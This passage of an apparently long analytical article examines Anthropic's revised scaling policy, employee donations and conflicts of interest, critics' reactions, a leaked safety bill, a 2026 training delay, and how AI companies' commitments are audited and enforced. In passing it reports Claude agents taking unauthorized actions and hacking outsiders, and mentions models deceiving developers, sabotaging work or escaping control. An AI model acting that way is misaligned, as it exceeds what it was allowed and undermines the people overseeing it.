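Most of the evaluators' possible future donors work at Anthropic, so they have never had to decide as outsiders whether to trust it. The seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued their pledges at $37.8 billion in March 2026, nearly four times the estimated fortune of Moskovitz, the largest funder of AI safety non-profits.

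*Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that each founder held about 240 million shares by the autumn. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the pledges were worth $112 billion at the November listing price, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Nine days after the listing, Nolan wrote that the company's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion, which would reduce the pledges to about $75 billion.

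Other employees may give a lot too. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own, and that about half of its staff take part in donation matching. Anthropic added three dollars for every dollar early employees gave, so one who donated shares worth $1 million could direct $4 million to charity. Shareholders bear the cost of this matching. Before the listing, Anthropic reported a large non-cash expense connected with charitable giving, according to Weinberg in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

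Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Some donors have already changed their plans. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats, reasoned in December 2025 that money given before this windfall would do more good than money given after, and said he would probably adjust his donations. Anthropic influenced him through its expected share price rather than its safety framework.

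On 18 October 2026 the company also promised 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. After one such rise, the fund could hold 7% of a company worth 50% more, which would make its shares in the company worth 2.1 times as much as before. The word "may" matters here, as it does in the RSP, because it leaves the decision to Anthropic's board. The company will own the fund outright.

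In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, Amodei defended the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility and cited this contribution as one of several costly things Anthropic had done for safety over the past year. The gift is expensive, but giving away 5% of its shares would cost a careless company as much as a careful one, so by Spence's reasoning it reveals little about whether Anthropic would stop when its work became dangerous.

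The fund is also unlikely to go mainly to outside safety research. Anthropic says it will keep its safety and interpretability research inside the company, because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. It says the fund could make large gifts to traditional non-profits, make payments to particular groups of people, or help workers who lose out because of AI. The fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

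Nobody has published figures on how much of the staff's giving reaches safety organisations. Many employees have ties to effective altruism, whose followers also give heavily to global health and animal welfare. One likely adviser to these donors is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds health charities in poor countries, to $1 billion. If only 1% of the founders' pledges, valued at the listing price, went to safety groups outside the company, those groups would receive about $1.1 billion. Small differences in the founders' preferences could therefore greatly change how much funding the field receives.

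Some of the money has gone into politics. By March 2026 Anthropic's employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians who support AI safety regulation, including Scott Wiener and Alex Bores. The company gave $20 million to a group that backs such candidates.

### Who may take the money, and who should judge the risk

Version 3.0 of the policy requires external reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, while defending it, noticed that this could be awkward, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits that might review the company. Transformer asked several organisations about their rules or looked them up.

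| Organisation | Rule in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR | Takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI | No published policy on donations from frontier companies' employees |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Transformer's publisher | Takes no money from frontier companies, and currently none from their employees |

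METR's written rule would still allow gifts from many of Anthropic's ordinary engineers. METR told Transformer that in practice it had usually been much stricter and had declined donations to protect its impartiality. That is reassuring, but a stricter written rule would be easier for outsiders to check.

Open Philanthropy disclosed its conflicts of interest when it made the OpenAI grant in 2017. Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy still gave Karnofsky the board seat. The disclosure let readers judge the conflict but did not remove it.

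Moskovitz and Tuna went further with Anthropic. In early 2025 they transferred their stake to a non-profit so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Whoever controls the non-profit will still have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise. Their spokesman declined to name it, so outsiders cannot tell which causes would benefit.

Employees who plan to donate their shares face the same conflict of interest. In the discussion under *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, one commenter argued that staff with influence over a company's risk assessments should ideally sell their shares in AI companies. An Anthropic employee who had pledged half of their shares to charity replied that owning them did not affect their decisions much, and that the good the money could do was worth the conflict. They had considered irrevocably committing all their shares, mainly so that the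 company would have one employee visibly free of this bias.

An employee who expects her donated shares to pay for thousands of malaria nets still has a reason to want the price to stay high, even though giving them away removes the temptation to get rich. Because that reason is unselfish, she may find it harder to distrust than greed. This could matter more under version 3.0, which leaves more to staff judgement.

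One employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 wrote down in advance what would make them quit. The list included a severe or wilful violation of the RSP, or misleading the public about it. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. After version 3.0 of the RSP removed the pause commitment, another forum user asked what would count as a violation if that did not. An employee's private rule about the RSP, like a donor's, may not specify whether changing the policy counts as breaking it.

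### Does the money soften criticism?

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer, which reported the accusation, disclosed that Coefficient is its main funder. Grantmakers turn down groups for many reasons, including doubts about their strategy, so a refusal alone does not show the motive. Coefficient has acknowledged that it supplies a large share of AI safety funding and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots.

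*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the EA Forum, describes how a funding bias could arise without anyone intending it or asking a charity to keep quiet. Anthropic's employees share friends, sources of information, advisers and a financial interest in the company's success. Each might honestly fund the safety groups that seemed most sensible, and together they could leave groups that oppose frontier development with little money.

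The post also considers the objection that Anthropic's thousands of employees disagree with one another. Some probably dislike the RSP revision and might fund the company's critics, just as drug company employees sometimes give to critics of the drug industry. The post responds that donors need only agree enough to skew their total giving. Growing government funding for AI safety would counteract that skew.

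So far the prospect of donations has not silenced the company's best-known critics. On the day of the listing, Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that Nobel and Turing Prize winners had signed a statement against Anthropic. The statement was linked to the Center for AI Safety, which had no published policy on donations from employees of frontier companies. But famous people have little to lose by offending a donor, and nobody would notice if a small charity softened a report or dropped a project.

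Researchers could still look for this effect, because much of the money has yet to arrive. They could record how often and in what terms safety groups criticise Anthropic now, then compare groups that later take money from its staff with similar groups that do not. They would have to allow for donors choosing groups that were already friendly to the company.

No funder appears to have announced a change of course because a company revised its framework. Moskovitz came closest in a November 2026 statement, in which he said that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down. But he and Tuna had moved their shares a year before version 3.0, and he did not mention the RSP in the statement. He was objecting to the race, and could have objected just as strongly if Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and never used it.

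## How advocates' support for the frameworks changed

Advocates have argued about safety frameworks in public since 2023, so their changes of mind are easier to follow than funders'. Many of the angriest responses to version 3.0 came from people who had never trusted the frameworks. Some supporters lost faith, but others who at first disliked the revision came to think it was better than the alternatives.

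### What each side predicted in 2023

After Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), people who feared AI had to decide what to ask governments for. In his essay *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky expected far more people to support pausing under certain conditions than pausing at once, since even someone who thought the danger remote could agree to stop if it appeared. He thought this wider agreement would make it easier to get "well-designed, well-enforced regulation". Hubinger's case for RSPs as "pauses done right" also depended on regulation, and both writers treated the companies' promises as a step towards law.

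Habryka and others wanted to tell politicians that AI was already advancing too fast. They favoured laws that would take effect immediately, especially limits on the computing power a company could use to train a model. A regulator can enforce such a limit without knowing whether a model is dangerous, whereas an if-then rule depends on tests of danger, which can be ambiguous. But a computing limit would also stop harmless models, so people who doubted the danger were unlikely to support it.

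The critics expected competition to lead the companies to weaken any promises they made. They also feared that politicians would accept voluntary frameworks as a substitute for law. This worry was common enough in 2023 that METR reworded its paper to address it.

The two sides were closer on timing than their slogans suggested. In 2026, Habryka did not think a short pause in the previous few years would have been useful in itself, but he would have supported one, mainly because it would have made later pauses more likely. He thought the best time to halt would be when AI reached about the level of capability he expected in early 2027. Karnofsky also wanted the world to be able to stop later. He hoped to prepare by getting people to agree on the conditions for stopping, whereas Habryka wanted to convince governments early that they would have to act.

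### Reactions to version 3.0

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but he thought it had broken promises that people relied on and that this would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He wrote that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent". Yudkowsky did not trust such promises to begin with, and he urged others to stop being surprised when they proved empty.

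Mowshowitz noticed that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to keep the old promise purely because it had made it. Habryka, for example, wanted the company to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but thought that stopping because of the RSP "would be weird", since it would look as though Anthropic had accidentally committed itself to leaving the race and now wanted to hold its rivals back. He and Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to face consequences for breaking its word, so that future promises would be worth something.

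Williams and Freund at first reacted badly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They were less worried than other critics because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and because the escape clause had always made the commitment conditional. After studying the new policy, they decided the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap made up for some of the loss. Drake Thomas also supported the revision but admitted that staff had oversold the old policy.

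Williams and Freund kept some of their objections. They argued that if Anthropic cannot act safely alone because its rivals will not, it should be pressing harder for regulation. They also feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything like a Risk Report.

Chris Painter of METR worried about the loss of the tripwire, warning that danger could now rise gradually with nothing to make a company stop. Williams and Freund argued that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted governments to act. They doubted that a Risk Report would have the same effect, even if Anthropic admitted in it that the risk was unacceptably high and carried on anyway.

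David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known online as davidad, went further than Anthropic in defending the change. He wrote that voluntary commitments could plausibly have been "baby steps" towards an international agreement in 2024, but he no longer thought so. He concluded that in 2026 "racing is the right move", even for someone who cared only about outcomes for most people now alive. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed with him about voluntary commitments. Bowman said the company had misjudged how favourable politics would be by 2026 and was trying to work out which firm commitments would have the most leverage. Habryka replied that a company cannot learn this by trying out firm commitments, because commitments made on a trial basis are not firm.

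Bowman treats the political climate as something that happened to Anthropic, but a commenter under Karnofsky's post argued that the company had helped create it. The commenter said Amodei had discouraged people from taking a pause seriously and should now say loudly that one was possible and desirable. Another commenter replied that version 3.0 was itself an attempt to change the climate, because Anthropic had used it to describe the protections the whole industry needed and to invite outside scrutiny. Anthropic started calling for a slowdown a few months later.

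### Do critics punish the wrong company?

Google DeepMind never made a pause commitment as firm as Anthropic's, and it has drawn much less anger for lacking one. If advocates punish only broken promises, a company can avoid their anger by promising nothing. Anthropic's defenders can fairly complain that it has had a worse year with advocates than companies that promised little, even though it promised the most and then openly admitted that it could not deliver.

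But Anthropic also gained goodwill from its promise. A heavy penalty for breaking such a promise can be useful, because it makes the promise a sign that the company is confident of keeping it. As an invented example, suppose that promising to pause earns a company 5 units of goodwill and breaking the promise loses it 12. A company that is 90% sure it will keep the promise expects to gain 5 − (0.1 × 12), or 3.8, so it makes the promise. A company that is only 50% sure expects to lose 1, so it doesn't.

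Now suppose advocates also criticise companies that promise nothing, and those companies lose 3 as a result. The doubtful company would rather lose 1 than 3, so it promises too, and outsiders can no longer distinguish it from the confident company. Advocates who want more companies to make commitments may therefore have to accept learning less from each one. The example also leaves out a company that is confident when it makes a promise and later learns that keeping it would do harm, which is how Karnofsky sees Anthropic.

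### How the predictions compare with events

Karnofsky and Hubinger were right that the frameworks would influence legislation. Mowshowitz credits the RSP with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and notes that California and New York then put the idea into law. But a duty to publish a framework is much weaker than the enforceable conditional pause Karnofsky and Hubinger had hoped for. The forced pause that Hubinger had thought possible has not happened, and he now describes version 3.0 of the RSP as relying on transparency rather than regulation.

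The critics correctly predicted that competition would weaken the promises. Anthropic largely cited competition when it explained the revision. One commenter who had defended responsible scaling policies told a critic that the critic's view had held up better than their own, and planned to write about the mistake.

It is much harder to establish whether the frameworks displaced stronger laws. Habryka believes politicians have been more willing to regulate AI directly than to adopt rules that depend on tests of danger. Karnofsky says he has seen almost no support for limiting the size of training runs, and that the computing thresholds he has seen in legislation only determine which companies must report to the government. Habryka answered that political support for slowing AI was about where he had expected it to be in 2023, or slightly better, because he had never expected much. Neither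 can know what would have happened if the safety community had spent those years campaigning for a computing limit.

Their exchange also soon became outdated. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models. Its head of policy, Jack Clark, and a colleague, Marina Favaro, argued that the world needed time to adjust because AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown.

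By the start of September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic stopped some cybersecurity tests after its agents acted without permission. For several weeks, it also stopped training unreleased models with the riskier forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the employees' July letter for the pauses. Roon, a commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked companies to act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events" next time.

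In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then called on the industry to improve models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He had become convinced of this only in the previous few months. Karnofsky and his colleagues had removed the pause commitment in February partly because they saw little political will for slowing down, but seven months later their chief executive was trying to create it. The revision may still have been right given what they knew at the time, but his call weakens the claim that the old hopes for regulation could no longer be met.

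### The leaked bill and Calvin's complaints

Because the frameworks were supposed to lead to regulation, advocates paid close attention to the laws Anthropic was asking for. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would have let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could have suspended a model.

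Shakeel Hashim of Transformer compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. He found the draft weaker, mainly because it made dangerous models much harder to block and let the evaluators who check models certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

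Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal lobbying, said the draft turned proposals the company had been making for months into bill text, and that some ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that nobody sends Congress their ideal law. But he thought a company that opened with these terms would probably settle for something worse.

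Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the draft bill had made him "viscerally angry". He published nine complaints about Anthropic's conduct over the previous year, which Mowshowitz reproduced. Four were about growth, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Two were about the company's rules: version 3.0 of the RSP, and a separate compliance framework that Calvin said placed no binding limits on how Anthropic uses its models internally. The other three concerned the draft bill, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed a faulty set-up for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic later retreated from that letter.

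Amodei replied at length, thanking Calvin and writing that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not get "harshly criticized basically every day". He called the first four items ordinary business that predated his appeal for a slower pace, and conceded that the company could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better. He conceded nothing on the RSP and the compliance framework, saying that Anthropic needed flexibility.

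He also gave his own list of things Anthropic had done for safety at commercial cost. It had supported California's safety law when regulation was unpopular, and the company says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had also delayed its Mythos model, fought the Pentagon and refused to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agreed that these choices were expensive but suspected that other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases.

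The two lists are hard to compare because they concern different questions. Amodei's list shows that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety. Calvin wanted to know what advocates could count on Anthropic to do next, and one of his nine complaints was about the main document Anthropic had written to tell them.

### The coalition statement and the protest

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic used "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", although it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. Constantin reported that one of the organisers' three charges concerned the February revision, in which Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The other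 two were that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken safety bills, and that it was presenting recursive self-improvement (using AI systems to build better AI systems) to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it.

The word "quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic explained the new policy at length, although its announcement didn't use the word "pause". The signatories' claim that Anthropic had used its reputation to attract employees matches what Thomas conceded about recruitment. But like the LessWrong critics, they named nobody who had joined because of that reputation.

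The introduction to the statement also said that it singled out Anthropic because, although rivals were racing too, only Anthropic presented itself as a safety company and used that reputation for commercial and political ends. Unless that reputation rested on promises Anthropic failed to keep, this reason doesn't answer the complaint about punishing the company that promised most. Much of the reputation rests on research and protections that Anthropic did deliver.

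Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The count is a poor measure of how many supporters Anthropic had lost, because it included people such as Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, who had presumably never wanted a company to pause. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds the opposite view and also signed. Writing on LessWrong as So8res, Soares was unsure whether it could be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But he argued that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to justify it.

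On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned in September, spoke to them. Restoring the pause commitment would not have satisfied the protesters, because it would have let Anthropic continue once its protections were ready.

Nolan reported nine days later that several prominent figures in AI safety had broken with Anthropic and now considered it a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knew believed Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it remained committed to putting safety at the centre of its work. Adler's remark is evidence of how bitter the quarrel had become, but not of how many people had changed their minds or why. If the February revision had been the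 main cause, the break would probably have come in the spring. By the autumn, advocates had several newer reasons to turn against the company, including the hacking incidents, the leaked bill and the speed at which AI was taking over AI research.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily slowed down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This will probably delay that model's release, but it does not affect anything Anthropic has already trained. Reports differed on what the company had delayed. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, referred to a release, but the article described a delay to training.

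Amodei said Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision. If the company is not satisfied in January, he said, it will wait longer. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reported that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable.

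In the same essay, Amodei moved closer to the critics of the leaked bill. He now wanted federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted the government to be able to block releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, a much broader power than the leaked bill would have given it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with him about the states. The timing suggests the criticism had some effect, although Cimino had already said in October that the company was working on new ideas.

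### How much did the delay slow things down?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gave a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two or three days, based on the forecasting model Lifland's group uses. Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low. Anthropic had postponed one training run but continued its research, so its staff could keep improving their methods.

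| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges, and they assume that the waits continue throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The waits have more effect than the six-week delay because they recur with each new model and keep the newest one out of the research that produces its successor. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was still unimpressed. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the slower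 speed to 85 km/h. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, in which case the six waits would total 84 days.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a delay so publicly would be outrageous and that somebody would expose it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who could in principle check what its computers were doing in December, which would be better than relying on a whistleblower.

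Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), so investors did not seem alarmed. But the rise may have had little to do with safety, because rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

### A delay without a pause commitment

Defenders of version 3.0 can point out that Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its promise to do so. It slowed down without an incident forcing it to, as Roon had asked. In April, Mowshowitz had written that he had more hope of a company taking a stand in the moment than of it keeping an earlier promise to take one. The delay fits that view well and counts against Giansiracusa's suspicion that Amodei simply wanted to keep going at full speed.

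The delay is also awkward for the same defenders because they had argued that a careful company should not stop while its rivals carried on, and Anthropic has now chosen to fall at least six weeks behind its own schedule. Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". One commenter on StanislavKrym's post used rough probabilities to reconcile the two positions. The commenter reasoned that if things have an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in front and a 60% chance with anyone else, dropping out of the race makes the world less safe.

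The same numbers can justify a short delay. Suppose six weeks of extra work would raise the chance of a good outcome with Anthropic in the lead from 80% to 82%, but Anthropic might lose the lead, which would lower the chance to 60%. If the probability of losing the lead is *q*, the chance of a good outcome is 82 − 22*q* per cent, which is better than 80% as long as *q* is below about 9%. A company with a comfortable lead could accept that risk more easily than one level with its rivals. The two-point improvement is invented, and someone who thinks Anthropic is no safer than its competitors would reject the calculation, since they wouldn't expect losing the lead to make a good outcome less likely.

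This reasoning resembles the pledge in version 3.0 to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The policy has a similar-sounding threshold of two years' progress in one, but it measures progress against different baselines. Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step, not required by the policy, to hold the company to a higher standard.

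For people who wanted a binding commitment, the delay's weakness is that Anthropic chose the standard and will decide in January whether it has met it. Under the first RSP, a recruit could at least have read beforehand which tests would stop training and what had to happen before it resumed. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". Six weeks is hardly an extended period, and Lifland's estimate suggests that Anthropic lost little progress. Extending the delay while a rival caught up would be much stronger evidence that Mowshowitz was wrong.

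The delay may still help Anthropic to recruit. Amodei wrote in the essay that many of the thousands of candidates the company had recruited joined because it was known for "some responsible or positive practice X". He asks those who accept to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in X. This is the most direct statement from a company's leader that safety practices affect where people work, and it describes how the race to the top is supposed to work. Mowshowitz liked the idea but objected that Anthropic selects people who fit its culture, so candidates have a reason to name X whether or not it swayed them. Amodei did not say how often X was the pause commitment.

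## Whether companies keep their commitments and what recourse people have

Few people who relied on a safety framework could check whether the company was following it, so they depended on outside auditors to notice breaches and on regulators or courts to act on them. But auditors mostly see what companies choose to publish, and the new state laws penalize companies for ignoring their frameworks but not for rewriting them.

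### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models' weights and reporting publicly on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first full check of whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments.

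The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the original wording. Two of them separately answered every question for every company, 480 answers in all, and the whole team settled any disagreements. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
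| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the area of the commitments closest to the RSP's security standards, with an average score of 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure matches the individual scores.) Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three, and only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme for detecting insider threats. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%.

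These scores measure disclosure. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get zero, though it might have good reason to keep quiet, since describing its defences can help a thief. Scores can also be too high. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, although eight made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also ignored leaks and news reports, so the reporting that OpenAI had denied its Superalignment team the chips it needed could not have affected the company's score.

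The two researchers disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, partly because vague wording left it unclear what the companies had agreed to do. For example, it was unclear what would count as "protecting children". Meta got that point for working with child protection groups, even though its encrypted messaging makes abuse harder to detect. The researchers credited constructive steps regardless of what else a company did, which was consistent but generous.

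A recruit in 2024 could have learned from Anthropic's 80% score that the company could document 24 of 30 fairly general good practices, but very little about whether it would stop training a dangerous model.

### The 2026 index and the Seoul promises

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. In July, its expert reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B−. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

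Grades for safety frameworks ran from B− down to F. No company did better than a D+ for existential safety.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic could still top the ranking less than five months after dropping its pause commitment because the index compares companies with one another. Someone who joined Anthropic because of the old policy would want to compare the company with its own earlier promises, which the ranking doesn't do. Other factors also affect ranks. For example, the Future of Life Institute put OpenAI ahead on risk assessment because OpenAI ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers.

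Trackers of the Seoul commitments have mostly looked at whether a company published a framework and what it contains. METR's index tracks which companies have published one. A 2025 study by Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Neither a framework's publication nor its score shows whether the company follows it.

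### An argument about one sentence

Finding a breach would mean comparing a specific promise with a specific decision. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried this in February 2026, when OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated it as its first model with "high" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for such a model, which were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. It argued that OpenAI had therefore also broken California's new AI safety law.

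OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also act on its own over long periods, and that its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could. It was confident that it had complied with the law.

OpenAI wrote the sentence, decided what it meant and ran the test that determined whether it applied, though it may well have been describing its intention honestly. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A safety framework has no second party, so an outsider who reads it differently has no equivalent claim.

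### What the new laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its rules to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk, and then follow it. The law does not specify how strict the framework must be. A company can make a material change if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

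New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach, but it gives companies 72 hours to report serious incidents, compared with California's 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date. From 2028 it will require large developers to have yearly independent audits, which no other state required when Illinois passed it. If the auditors can see internal records, they could answer the question Wang and colleagues could not.

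The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The code is stricter than the American laws in one important way, because signatories agree to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks, or restrict or withdraw the model. This is fairly close to a pause commitment, although each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

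| | If a company changes its framework | If it departs from its framework | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | State attorney general |
| EU code | Sends the new text to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with reasons | Must record each departure and explain it to the AI Office | European Commission, which can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act |

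The last column does not list recruits, donors or investors. They can complain to an official, but the official may not take up the case.

The American fines are also small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. At that rate, a European fine of 3% of annual revenue would be roughly $2 billion, which would matter even to Anthropic. In California, the publicity from an attorney general's lawsuit would probably worry a company more than the fine.

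Even if SB 53 had covered the RSP, it would not have prevented Anthropic's February revision. Anthropic would only have had to publish the new policy and explain it, and it did both on the first day. These laws could make a difference when a company leaves a promise on its website but quietly ignores it. SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

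### Anthropic's second framework

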